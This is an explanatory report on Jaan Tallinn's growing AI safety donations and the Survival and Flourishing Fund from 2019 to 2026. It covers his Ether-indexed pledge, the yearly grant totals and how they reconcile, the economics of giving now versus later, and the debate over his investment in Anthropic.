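# Jaan Tallinn's Growing AI Safety Donations and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2019 to 2026

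## Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the question of when to give

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor who helped found Skype and now gives away tens of millions of dollars a year. Most of the organisations he supports work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of the money passes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which he has backed since it began in 2019. According to his yearly reports, he donated $4.3 million in 2020 and $51 million in 2024. One explanation for the increase is that Tallinn came to think powerful AI was close and wanted to spend the money while it could still help. Other explanations concern his assets, which included cryptocurrency that rose in price over the same years and shares in private companies that he could not easily turn into cash.

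### Tallinn's money and his worry about AI

Tallinn co-founded Kazaa, a file-sharing service of the early 2000s, and then used similar technology to help build Skype. He was also one of the first engineers Skype employed, according to Kahn's *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (2020). He invested the proceeds in European technology start-ups. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) reports that he was an early investor in DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later bought, and in Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.

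It is hard to say how rich this made him. Kahn cited a rival publication's estimate of $900 million for 2019, but that figure is a poor guide to his wealth in later years. Anthropic did not yet exist, and Ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, gained 144% between the start of 2020 and the publication of Kahn's article that November. Tallinn told Kahn that he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency, and that selling coins before donating would have incurred capital gains tax and left him with less to give.

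Tallinn sometimes donated cryptocurrency directly. He gave Faculty, a London AI company, 350 Ether in January 2018, then worth about $434,000, and 50 Bitcoin in March 2020, worth about $316,000, to pay for safety research. These gifts were unusual for him, since his investment company owned just under 9% of Faculty. In 2018 he described the organisations he supported as almost entirely nonprofits, reasoning that anyone who pursues both profit and the good of the world has to trade one off against the other.

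Kahn traced Tallinn's fear of AI to the DeepMind investment, but in 2018 Tallinn credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose posts on the blog Overcoming Bias had introduced him to recursive self-improvement. This is the idea, put forward by the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, that an AI able to improve its own design could produce a better designer, which would improve the design again, until people could no longer switch the system off. Tallinn said he checked such arguments as he would check a program, looking for a bug, and gave some probability to any argument in which he could find none. His own account of what persuaded him deserves more weight than a journalist's summary.

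By 2018 Tallinn considered the self-improvement story one possibility among several. He had also come to take seriously a slower danger, in which AI systems reach or pass human ability without understanding their own workings. People would then no longer be the best planners on the planet, even without a sudden runaway in a laboratory. He could not say when any of this might happen, and he named the unknown amount of time left as the main exception to a decade that had otherwise gone well.

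His early giving followed a simple rule. When capable people with the right aims turned up, he gave them seed money, and if they stayed and became productive he gave them more. In about ten years that came to somewhere between ten and twenty organisations and projects. He also helped to found two of the institutions in the field, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute in the United States. ("Existential risk" means a threat to the survival or the whole future of humanity.)

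### What the Survival and Flourishing Fund is

In 2017 Tallinn, who had a habit of giving early funding to promising people, decided to give much more, and he could not easily sift that many requests alone. He turned to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that the mathematician Andrew Critch had co-founded to help research institutions with their work. BERI made grants from Tallinn's donations for a while and then handed the job over. SFF started in 2019 with a BERI grant of about $2 million, which was also Tallinn's money. Critch set up SFF with Tallinn's support. The two of them and Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, then developed its decision process, the S-Process, in which evaluators estimate what each further dollar is worth and a simulation uses those estimates to divide the budget.

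The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a slightly misleading name, because it recommends grants that donors then pay. It calls itself a "virtual fund", and its staff run a website, collect applications, organise people to evaluate them and publish the resulting amounts. The donors, whom SFF calls Funders, "always have final say" over whether to carry out a recommendation, according to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*.

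Much of the money for charities comes from a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and other donor-advised funds sometimes contribute. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, which holds the donated money until granting it to others. Donors give up ownership when they put the money in, and after that can only advise on where it should go.

Businesses are funded separately, through a sister company called Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC). According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, SFC is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose, and Tallinn is its primary client. SFC gives companies "non-dilutive" grants, for which it takes no shares, and develops the software used to run the rounds. Independent researchers can apply only with a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives the money on their behalf.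 Small projects also use sponsors, so the grants for AI Impacts, a research group, went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the early ones for LessWrong went to the Center for Applied Rationality.

A donor-advised fund makes it easy to overstate how much somebody has given, because a person can put $20 million into such an account, count it as donated, and leave it there for ten years. Tallinn therefore counts what he calls endpoint grants, meaning money that reaches the organisation that will spend it. Tallinn (2025), in *Jaan Tallinn’s 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, reported $51 million of endpoint grants for 2024, excluding another $2.0 million for administration and software. This is the right measure of how fast money moved, though it does not show how quickly the recipients spent it.

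In each round, a Funder is a donor whose money the round allocates. A Recommender reads the applications and estimates how valuable money would be to each applicant. A Speculator has a budget for approving grants before the round has decided. In 2025, Tallinn was the only Funder and twelve people served as Recommenders, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* put the number of Speculators at about 40 in February of that year. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, an early Speculator, wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that he had $200,000 to direct.

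The group is fairly close-knit. Critch designed much of the process, is one of the Speculators, and in the first round of 2021 received a recommendation of $898,000 for his own research at Berkeley. Tallinn has explained the geography, at least. He says that when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a few more in Oxford, and he found his collaborators there.

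Tallinn was not always the only Funder, or even obviously the main one. Every grant that SFF lists for 2019 came from its own donor-advised fund. In 2020 that fund shared the rounds with Tallinn, giving separately, and with Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) names all three as Funders, each free to trust the six Recommenders to a different degree. Adding up the grants on SFF's list by source gives these sums for the four rounds of 2020 and 2021, in thousands of dollars:

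| Round | Tallinn | SFF's own fund | McCaleb | Casey and Family Foundation | Tallinn's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, first half | 920 | 650 | 250 | 0 | 51% |
| 2020, second half | 2,705 | 650 | 250 | 0 | 75% |
| 2021, first half | 9,513 | 0 | 243 | 0 | 98% |
| 2021, second half | 8,859 | 0 | 250 | 500 | 92% |

McCaleb's contribution hardly changed from round to round, while Tallinn's grew about tenfold. The 2020 shares also understate Tallinn's part, because SFF's own fund had started with his money. Tallinn is listed as the sole funder of every grant in the first round of 2022.

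SFF now gives the total for its 2026 Main Round as $63.64 million, well above the $14–28 million its organisers had expected to distribute. Most of the difference came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who joined Tallinn as a funder. The amounts listed under Moskovitz's name total roughly $29 million. Those under Tallinn's total about $34 million, including some $9 million in matching pledges that he pays only if the recipients raise money elsewhere. Tallinn remains the larger funder, but by a much smaller margin than in earlier rounds since 2021.

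### Giving now or giving later

A donor with a fortune to give away has to decide when to give it. Money given this year lets an organisation hire this year, and those hires may train others or produce results that later work depends on. Money held back can grow. At a return of 7% a year, $10 million becomes about $19.7 million in ten years, and by then the donor should also know more about which organisations deserve it. Waiting therefore looks attractive unless the work is worth much more if done early.

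The calculation changes if there may be a date after which money cannot help. Suppose the donor thinks there is a 50% chance that, within those ten years, AI will have gone disastrously wrong or disrupted the economy so much that grants no longer buy anything useful. The expected value of the $19.7 million is then about $9.8 million, slightly less than the donor could have given at the start. This is why AI timelines, which are estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed people at most important work, matter to philanthropists. "Short timelines" means within a few years. The shorter a donor's timelines, the less there is to gain from waiting. But if the donor owns part of an AI company, the progress that brings the deadline nearer may also raise the share price.

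Tallinn made a version of this argument in 2018. Half in jest, he said that he gave a very significant probability to the human economy not surviving the arrival of human-level AI, and that there was no point in having as much money as possible when money stopped meaning anything. He concluded that he had to scale up his giving. But he also said that he did not know when human-level AI would arrive, and the argument would hold, with less force, for someone who expected it in thirty years. His remark is good evidence that beliefs about AI lay behind his initial decision to give more, but it does not show whether short timelines in particular drove the rise between 2020 and 2024.

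A donor who wants to give quickly faces several practical questions, which Tallinn has met in roughly this order. The donor first needs an amount for the year, which Tallinn set for 2020 to 2024 with a public pledge that rose and fell with the price of Ether. He then has to decide whether his timelines justify giving more, and whether he has the cash to do so. Next he has to choose recipients, which Tallinn mostly leaves to the S-Process. A round takes six to eight months from its announcement to its recommendations, which is too long for some applicants, so Speculation Grants pay them first and SFF deducts the money from whatever the round later recommends. Tallinn's money also goes out outside SFF's usual rounds, through Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme he funded in 2023; through SFF's Initiative Committee, which picks recipients without taking applications; and through gifts he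 makes himself. He uses matching pledges, which promise money in proportion to what an organisation raises elsewhere, to bring in other donors. Finally, someone has to check who received the money and how long it took to reach them.

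## How much to give each year: the pledge and the totals

Tallinn made a public pledge about how much he would give from 2020 to 2024. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, posted on LessWrong in 2020, he said he had written up his philanthropic policies and was making the commitment, and that he was doing so "for common knowledge". Knowing roughly what a large donor will spend helps charities plan their hiring and helps other donors judge where their own money is still needed.

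He fixed the promise in Ether. In each of the five years his donations would pay for endpoint grants worth at least 20,000 Ether, valued at the lowest price that Ether reached during the year:

minimum for the year = 20,000 × lowest price of one Ether in that year

In 2021 the lowest price was $718.11, so the minimum was $14,362,200.

### How the rule behaves when prices move

Suppose Ether starts the year at $1,000. Tallinn can then owe at most $20 million, because the year's lowest price cannot be higher than $1,000. If Ether falls to $800 in March, the most he can owe drops to $16 million, and a recovery to $3,000 by December does not raise it. He learns the exact amount only when the year ends, but from January he knows an upper limit, and once he has given that much he has kept the promise whatever the market does next.

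This suits a donor whose wealth is mostly in cryptocurrency, as Tallinn told Kahn his was in 2020. Shapira, one of SFF's Recommenders for 2026, also writes in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026) that Tallinn bought into crypto early and did well. A pledge in dollars is risky for such a donor. A promise of $20 million a year would take 5,000 coins with Ether at $4,000 but 40,000 with Ether at $500, so he would have to sell the most coins when he was poorest. Tallinn's rule never requires more than 20,000 coins a year, because that many coins fetch at least the minimum on any day of the year. (Capital gains tax could raise the number if he sold the coins first, but he sometimes gave the coins themselves.) A donor could put aside 100,000 Ether at the start and be sure of keeping the promise for all five years.

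This protection reduces the amount recipients are guaranteed, because a single day's low price can set the minimum for the whole year. If Ether climbs from $1,000 in January to $4,000 in December, the donor's 20,000 coins end the year worth $80 million, but the minimum stays at $20 million. The rule does not make up the difference later. If the price falls to a low of $1,500 the following year, the new minimum is $30 million, even if Ether spent months at $4,000.

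Even so, tying the pledge to Ether made it far larger than a dollar pledge made on the same date would probably have been. At Ether's lowest price in 2020, the first year's minimum was about $2 million. If Tallinn had pledged that dollar amount every year, he would have owed about $11 million over five years. The five minimums actually totaled about $102 million.

The formula does not depend on AI. Two donors who made the same pledge would owe the same minimum, even if one expected human-level AI in three years and the other in thirty. The size of the minimum is therefore not evidence of when Tallinn expected human-level AI. If his expectations affected his giving in these years, the effect should appear in what he gave above the minimum.

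### What he gave against the minimum

Tallinn reported on each year in the following April or May. His figures, in millions of dollars, compare with the minimum as follows:

| Year | Lowest price of Ether | Minimum | Reported giving | Giving as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $107 (implied) | about 2 | 4.3 | about 2 |
| 2021 | $718.11 | 14.4 | 22 | 1.53 |
| 2022 | $993.64 | 19.9 | 23 | 1.16 |
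| 2023 | $1,190.03 | 23.8 | 44 | 1.85 |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | 42.0 | 51 | 1.21 |

Tallinn beat the minimum every year, and over the five years he gave about $144 million, roughly 40% more than he had promised. He compiles these figures himself from his donation records.

Giving rose by $46.7 million between 2020 and 2024. Increases of $17.7 million in 2021 and $21 million in 2023 made up 83% of that rise. Giving hardly changed in 2022 and grew by $7 million in 2024.

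The pledge can explain much of the 2021 increase in Tallinn's giving but very little of the 2023 increase. In 2021 the minimum rose almost sevenfold, so he had to give at least three times as much as in 2020 to keep his word. In 2023 the minimum rose by only a fifth, but he nearly doubled his giving and ended $20.2 million above the minimum. In 2024 the minimum rose by 76%, but he could have met it by giving the same amount as in 2023.

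The multiple in the last column shows no upward trend. It was highest in 2020 and 2023 and lowest in 2022 and 2024. If Tallinn had grown steadily more anxious to spend, it might have kept rising. This is only weak evidence that he had not, since the multiple also falls whenever Ether does well. In dollars, he exceeded the minimum by $2 million in 2020 and $9 million in 2024.

*Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2024) reports $44 million for 2023, including about $0.8 million for software and administration, but the $51 million for 2024 excludes such costs. Leaving them out of both years makes the 2024 increase $7.8 million instead of $7 million. The 2021 total includes $1.9 million given to organisations that pass money on to others, so part of it probably does not qualify as endpoint grants. Even without the $1.9 million, Tallinn would have been 40% above the minimum.

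Tallinn's total for 2021 also left out a substantial charitable project. He mentioned in April 2022 that it was under way and that he might count it in a later year. He thought this likely if the Ether price held, because the pledge would then require more money than the S-Process alone could handle. If the lowest price in 2022 had been $2,500, he would have been committed to giving $50 million, while SFF's two rounds in 2021 had distributed less than $20 million in total. Ether then fell to $993.64, which made the minimum for 2022 $19.9 million. This is the only year in which the protection against a crash plainly mattered, and the year in which he came closest to giving only the minimum.

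### What the fund's rounds distributed

SFF publishes its own totals, which do not follow Tallinn's calendar years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives an estimate made before each round and the total announced after it. The grants on SFF's list can also be added up as a check. In millions of dollars:

| Round | Estimate | Announced total | Sum of listed grants |
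|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, third quarter | none found | none found | 0.9 |
| 2019, fourth quarter | 1–2 | 2.01 | 0.9 |
| 2020, first half | 0.8–1.5 | 1.82 | 1.8 |
| 2020, second half | 2.5–3 | 3.63 | 3.6 |
| 2021, first half | 9–10 | 9.76 | 9.8 |
| 2021, second half | 8–12 | 9.61 | 9.6 |
| 2022, first half | 5–10 | 8.06 | 8.7 |
| 2022, second half | 8 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 2023, first half | 10 | 21 | 20.1 |
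| 2023, second half | 9–21 | 21.29, with 9.62 from Lightspeed Grants | 11.2, without Lightspeed |
| 2024, main round | 5–15 | 19.86 | 19.9 |
| 2024, chip controls | 1–4 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 2024, Initiative Committee | none | none | 16.6 |
| 2025 | 10–20 | 34.92 | 34.3 |
| 2026, Main Round | 14–28 | 63.64 | 63.1 |

The round for chip controls funded work on "flexHEGs", mechanisms built into AI hardware that could enforce rules about how people use it. SFF lists the Initiative Committee's grants alongside those from the rounds, although the committee is not a round, and they make up two-fifths of the 2024 total.

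The two columns mostly agree. Small differences are expected because the published recommendations are not quite final. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) warns that some grants may fall through if they are too laborious for Tallinn to finalise, and that others may appear later. The last round of 2019 differs more: SFF announced $2.01 million but lists only $0.92 million. SFF does not explain the gap, but its list for that year covers only its own donor-advised fund, so grants that other donors paid may be missing.

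2025 also has two totals. The smaller is the $34.33 million recommended as a result of the Recommenders' evaluations. The larger adds $0.59 million that Speculators had already paid to some applicants beyond what the round later recommended for them.

SFF's estimates have usually been too low. Of the thirteen rounds for which it published one, ten exceeded the estimated range, three finished within it (both rounds of 2021 and the first of 2022), and none fell below it. Some exceeded it only slightly, and the second round of 2023 did so only because SFF included the Lightspeed money. But the first round of 2023 distributed twice the estimate, and the 2025 round, for which Tallinn had promised at least $10 million, ended with recommendations for more than three times that.

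Applicants can treat the estimate in these announcements as closer to a minimum. As with the Ether pledge, Tallinn names a sum he is confident of giving, then decides the actual amount after seeing what there is to fund. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the 2025 process let him make some final adjustments before he settled on the grants.

There is partial evidence of how much more Tallinn might have given in 2025. In a round, the Funder states how much he values leaving each successive dollar to each Recommender's judgement. For *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) reran the simulation, once with an extra $5 million and once with an extra $15 million. Tallinn's inputs covered only the first $5 million. For the remaining $10 million, SFF had to extrapolate, dividing the money among Recommenders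 in proportion to the values he had already entered.

The Recommenders still had organisations to support. With the extra $15 million, METR, which tests what AI models can do, would have received $1.21 million more, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, $0.95 million more. The exercise shows which organisations were next in line for money, but not whether the next $15 million would have done as much good as the last. Tallinn had also expressed no view on most of that extra money.

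The listed grants add up to $1.8 million for 2019, $5.4 million for 2020, $19.4 million for 2021, $18.2 million for 2022, $31.2 million for 2023, $40.6 million for 2024 and $34.3 million for 2025, or about $151 million in total. This is close to the figure Estonian World reported in 2026, that Tallinn had helped direct about $150 million through SFF to more than 300 projects, though the $151 million includes several million dollars from other donors and some matching pledges that recipients may never have drawn.

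### Why the two sets of figures differ

Tallinn's yearly totals and SFF's cannot be laid side by side without some work, because SFF's include other people's money and his include grants that never went near SFF. The first problem is easy to remove, since the list gives the source of every grant. Taking only the amounts under Tallinn's name leaves these figures, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Tallinn's reported giving | Under his name on SFF's list | Share | Difference |
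|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 84% | 0.7 |
| 2021 | 22 | 18.4 | 84% | 3.6 |
| 2022 | 23 | 18.2 | 79% | 4.8 |
| 2023 | 44 | 29.7 | 67% | 14.3 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39.2 | 77% | 11.8 |
| All five | 144.3 | 109.1 | 76% | 35.2 |

SFF's list therefore accounts for about three-quarters of what he reported. The share was lowest in 2023, the year of the larger increase in his giving. His reported total grew by $21 million between 2022 and 2023, while the grants under his name on SFF's list grew by about $11.5 million, so a little under half of the increase came from outside the listed grants.

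Most of that outside money can be traced. In a comment on Tallinn's overview, a reader who posts as Diziet picked out the ten largest donations of 2023. Four of them, totalling $5.8 million, have no match on SFF's list for that year: $2.8 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, and $1 million each to a cooperative AI laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and an organisation called Meridian Prime. (SFF separately recommended $223,000 for Tegmark's group.) Lightspeed Grants accounts for up to $9.62 million more, depending on how much of that programme's money was Tallinn's. Software and administration add the $0.8 million already mentioned.

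That comes to $16.2 million, more than the $14.3 million difference to be explained. Either other donors supplied part of the Lightspeed money, or some of the four gifts passed through Lightspeed, or Tallinn did not count in 2023 everything that SFF recommended in its 2023 rounds. There is good reason to think the last of these happened. Five of the ten largest donations match SFF's recommendations to the thousand dollars, including $1,733,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. But the ten do not include three other grants that SFF lists, two to the research group FAR AI, of $2,028,000 and $1,063,000, and one of $1,098,000 to Redwood Research. Any of these would have ranked among the ten if Tallinn had paid it in one piece that year, since the smallest of the ten was $909,000. The evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center appears among the ten with $1,846,000,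 although SFF recommended $3,247,000.

The missing amounts may have been paid in smaller instalments, in a different year or, in some cases, not at all. Speculation Grants would produce this pattern. Similarly, in 2021 SFF recommended about $2.8 million of Tallinn's money for two regranting funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, but his total for that year includes only $1.9 million for all the regranting organisations he supported. At least $0.9 million of the recommended money must fall outside that total, presumably because he paid it in 2022.

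Grants are paid after a round is announced, so a recommendation made in the autumn can become a payment in the next calendar year. It is not entirely clear which year Tallinn counts such payments in. His figure for the first three months of 2025 excluded "2024 grants that were slow to disburse", which suggests that he had already counted them towards 2024. If he has always done this, the timing of rounds explains less of the difference, and payments in instalments explain more.

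For the pledge years, the reconciliation shows no sign that Tallinn inflated his totals by counting contributions from SFF's other donors, and where he and SFF both give details, they usually agree. But the reconciliation is not precise enough to confirm a difference of a few million dollars between one year and the next. The two steps in his giving are much larger than that and would remain under any plausible shift of payments between years, though the $1 million increase from 2021 to 2022 might disappear.

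### After the pledge

Tallinn announced in April 2025 that the pledge had ended and that his philanthropy would continue. He did not name a new pledge then and does not seem to have made one since. He also does not seem to have published an overview of 2025, which, going by previous years, would have come out in April or May 2026. He did say that he had made over $4 million of endpoint grants in the first quarter of 2025 and had promised at least $10 million to that year's SFF round.

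Tallinn was the round's only Funder, and about $9.7 million of the $34.92 million that SFF expected to distribute consisted of matching pledges. The round would therefore cost him about $25 million if no recipient raised the outside money and about $35 million if all of them did. The $4 million from the first quarter may overlap with Speculation Grants that SFF counted in the round, so adding it could count some money twice. Even if it was separate and every match paid out, he would have needed to give another $12 million elsewhere to equal his 2024 total. He may well have done so, since he gave about that much outside SFF in 2024 and more in 2023. But SFF lists no grants after 2024 from the Initiative Committee, which contributed to his large 2024 total.

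Tallinn's giving in recent years looks steadier in the open rounds alone than in the headline totals. Without the Initiative Committee and the matching pledges, the money under his name in SFF's rounds was $18.4 million in 2021, $18.2 million in 2022, $29.7 million in 2023, $22.6 million in 2024 and $24.6 million in 2025. The 2026 Main Round adds about $25.1 million. On this measure, his giving peaked in 2023 and has since been fairly steady, about a third higher than in 2021 and 2022. Matching pledges add $9 million to $10 million in each of the last two years.

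The 2026 total is much larger because of Moskovitz's money. Before the round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million that year, including $2 million to $4 million for each of three smaller rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The Main Round alone exceeded the $40 million upper estimate by more than $23 million. Tallinn's part of the Main Round, with or without the matching pledges, is close to what it was in 2025.

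SFF was due to announce the three smaller rounds by the end of November 2026 and had not yet done so by the middle of that month. Tallinn is the only Funder it has named for them. If the rounds match the estimates, they will raise the 2026 total under his name from $34 million to between $40 million and $46 million, though past rounds suggest that the estimates may again be low. He has also promised at least $5 million, and possibly $10 million, to a prize announced on SFF's website. The prize is for arranging inspections in which AI laboratories, under independent supervision, check one another's security before a new model is released. The round totals don't include this money.

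## Whether to give faster: AI timelines, wealth and cash

Since the pledge ended, no public rule has set how much Tallinn gives each year. Whether he should give more now depends on how long he thinks money will stay useful, and on how fast his money grows if he keeps it.

### What a year's delay costs

Take a donor whose assets grow 20% a year and who thinks there is a 25% chance each year that money will come too late to help. (Both numbers are only for illustration.) The value of a dollar held for a year, measured against a dollar given now, is

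1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90

so the donor loses a tenth by waiting. After two years the held dollar is worth 0.81 of a dollar given now, and after five years 0.59, even though it has grown to almost $2.50 on paper.

Waiting to give is better only if the yearly chance of being too late is below g/(1 + g), where g is the yearly growth rate of the donor's assets. The faster the assets grow, the shorter the donor's timelines must be to justify giving early. At 20% growth the threshold is one in six, and a steady yearly chance of that size means roughly even odds that money will still be useful after four years. At 7% growth the threshold is about one in fifteen, and a donor who sees even odds that money will still be useful after ten years is already close to it.

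The chance may vary from year to year. A donor who puts it at 5% for the coming year and 40% for the year after would gain by holding the money for one year (1.20 × 0.95 = 1.14) and then giving it all away. This works only if the donor can predict the bad year, and Tallinn has said for years that he does not know when it will come.

The calculation also assumes that every dollar given now is equally useful, but the first million goes to the best project and the tenth to a weaker one. Suppose the donor has already funded this year's best projects, and the next one is only 80% as good as what he expects to find next year. Then a dollar held back is worth 0.90 after allowing for the risk, while a dollar spent now is worth 0.80. Short timelines are a reason to give more this year, but they justify giving everything only if there is enough good work to fund.

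### Why a worried donor might hold AI shares

The assets in that example grow at the same rate whatever happens to AI. Shares in an AI company gain most if AI moves fast, which is also when safety work has the least time and may need the most money. To see what difference this makes, imagine that next year AI will turn out to be moving either fast or slowly, with equal odds:

| | AI moves fast | AI moves slowly |
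|---|---|---|
| Chance that money comes too late | 45% | 5% |
| Value of $1 in ordinary assets after a year | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Value of $1 in AI shares after a year | $2.00 | $0.40 |

Both investments return 20% on average, and the average chance of being too late is still 25%. If a dollar does the same good in either case, a dollar invested in ordinary assets does as much good as $0.90 given now, as before, while a dollar invested in AI shares does only as much as $0.74. The shares do worse because they pay out mostly when the money is likely to be too late.

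Now suppose a dollar does three times as much good if AI moves fast. The value of holding ordinary assets falls to 0.78 of a dollar given now, while the value of holding AI shares rises to 0.92. The shares are then the better asset to hold, but giving immediately is still slightly better. On these numbers, the shares beat ordinary assets once a dollar does about 1.7 times as much good in the fast case, but they beat immediate giving only if it does more than six times as much.

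All of this assumes the donor can sell. If AI moves fast and the donor has only a 50% chance of finding a buyer in time, the value of the shares drops from 0.92 to 0.51.

In an online exchange in 2025, Tallinn summarised his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He was open to improving it, but said that any improvement had to allow for three facts: prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, the size of his giving is correlated with his net worth, and his giving is "more needed in the worlds where AI progresses faster". The last two facts together make the case for AI shares given in the table. When a reader asked whether he had taken any profit out of Anthropic and could do so in time, he acknowledged that illiquidity was "a big constraint" and that the policy did not work too well if timelines were very short.

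Rauno Miljand, who runs Tallinn's investment company Metaplanet with him, has said it would be good news if Anthropic's value fell to zero, since that would probably mean that nobody had reached superintelligence and that humanity had gained some years. His remarks appear in *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*, a summary by the Estonian public broadcaster ERR of a September 2026 Wall Street Journal profile. His reasoning holds if Anthropic fails because AI stalls. But Anthropic could also fail because a competitor overtook it, and then Tallinn would lose the money in the situation he was saving it for. Metaplanet's stake in Elon Musk's SpaceXAI partly offsets that risk.

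### The quarrel over Anthropic

Some people who share Tallinn's fears criticise the policy. Remmelt Ellen, who helps run the research training programme AI Safety Camp, criticised Anthropic's early backers in a 2025 essay, and Tallinn replied in the comments. Ellen's main objection was that the investment may have done more harm than the safety work it pays for can undo. He argued that Anthropic would have found it harder to start without Tallinn and Moskovitz, and that it might have lost much of its base if the wider AI safety community had refused to support it. Ellen admitted that the community would then have given up its influence at Anthropic and any financial gains, but he still thought it would have been better to coordinate against another company trying to build human-level AI.

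Tallinn disagreed. He thought that in most alternative histories, venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, as they funded other companies founded by people leaving OpenAI, and perhaps at a better valuation. His impression was that the founders simply did not want investors' demand for profit to weigh heavily on their early strategy. Ellen then conceded that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway. Tallinn conceded that investors known to care about safety may have helped with early recruiting, though he wasn't sure. Venture capitalists could have replaced his money, but not the reassurance his name may have given safety researchers deciding whether to join.

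Ellen's other complaint was that people read an investment as an endorsement, which makes it harder for the investor to criticise the company later. He suggested that Tallinn publish his concerns before investing. Tallinn agreed that signalling approval was a real drawback. It had made him hesitate at the time, and he had discussed it on a call with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But when he imagined having declined, the outcome did not seem obviously better to him.

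Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose b-money proposal anticipated Bitcoin, turned down the same opportunity. He said he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, take part in something he judged would increase the risk of catastrophe, or let a financial interest bias what he thought and said about the company.

Tallinn had cited Dai's refusal while granting that the criticism was fair under functional decision theory. He used the term loosely, to mean choosing a policy as if everyone in a similar position would follow it. If one worried investor refuses, someone else may invest instead, but if all of them refuse, a new laboratory might lose its most sympathetic backers. Dai rejected this account of his decision, saying he had relied mostly on common-sense ethics. He suspected that people differ too much in temperament and values for one person's choice to reveal much about another's.

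Their disagreement is therefore less about decision theory than about what Tallinn got for his money. If venture capital would have replaced his investment, he did little harm by investing, but he can't claim to have made Anthropic possible either. He could still gain influence and profit.

By his own account, Tallinn has had little influence over the AI companies he invested in. In April 2023 he told Semafor, in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, that he had invested to "displace money that doesn't care" and that this "Plan A" had failed. He was disappointed that Anthropic and the other laboratories he had backed had not signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. He co-founded the institute. In May 2026 he told the physicist Steve Hsu, on the podcast Manifold, that individual shareholders had less and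 less of a voice as Anthropic grew. He said he had played no direct part in Anthropic's decision to delay releasing Mythos, a powerful new model.

That leaves profit as the main defence of the policy, though it may not have been his main motive at first. CNBC's sources say he did not expect Anthropic to become profitable when he invested in 2021, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. If they are right, he invested mainly to help a company that took safety seriously, and funding safety work from the gains became important later.

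Dai's worry about bias is harder to test. Tallinn has publicly criticized AI companies while owning the shares, and he funds groups whose proposals would reduce the value of his investment if governments adopted them. He has also praised Anthropic, calling its restraint over Mythos the first serious counterexample to the view that companies will not regulate themselves, and nobody can say whether he would have judged the company more harshly without a stake in it.

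### What Tallinn has said about timelines

In his most urgent-sounding remark, from May 2024, Tallinn was ranking priorities and said nothing about how fast he should spend his money. He wrote beneath the overview of his 2023 giving that the top priority should be to "(quickly!) slow down the extinction race". A reader had asked him which branches of rationality, the study of how to think and decide well, looked most promising, and had suggested recommending certain kinds of fiction to people moving into policy work. Tallinn answered that slowing the race came first and would leave time for more deliberate projects like that one.

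The most direct question came a year later, when a reader of his overview of 2024 asked whether he had a plan for the end of his giving in light of his timelines. Tallinn, posting as jaan (2025), replied that he had "no plan" and that his timelines were "quite uncertain". He added that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was not at all obvious what to spend it on. This is poor support for the claim that short timelines drove the increase, because the question invited him to say so and he instead talked about uncertainty and the difficulty of finding good uses for the money.

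In the same discussion, someone from the AI Futures Project thanked Tallinn for helping to get the group started. The group's scenario, *AI 2027*, depicts AI overtaking people within a few years. Funding the group doesn't mean Tallinn believes its forecast, and he replied about his own timelines a few lines away in the discussion.

Tallinn has said that his giving is more needed if AI moves faster, which links timelines to philanthropy. But he said this to defend owning AI shares, which is an argument for keeping money invested now and giving it later. His concession about liquidity is an argument against waiting, since very short timelines would leave him unable to carry out that plan.

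He was no more definite in 2026, when he told Hsu that nobody knows how the future will unfold and that the situation was changing by the day. He guessed that the world spends about $1 trillion a year on building AI and less than $1 billion on making it safe. When Hsu asked about strategy, Tallinn said that about seventeen years earlier he had supported a few niche groups and tried to make AI safety respectable in universities. Later he concentrated on legislators, and when that made no progress with the current American administration, he turned to building public demand for rules. He had moved to methods that might work sooner, or that at least might work, but he did not say that he was giving more money because there was less time.

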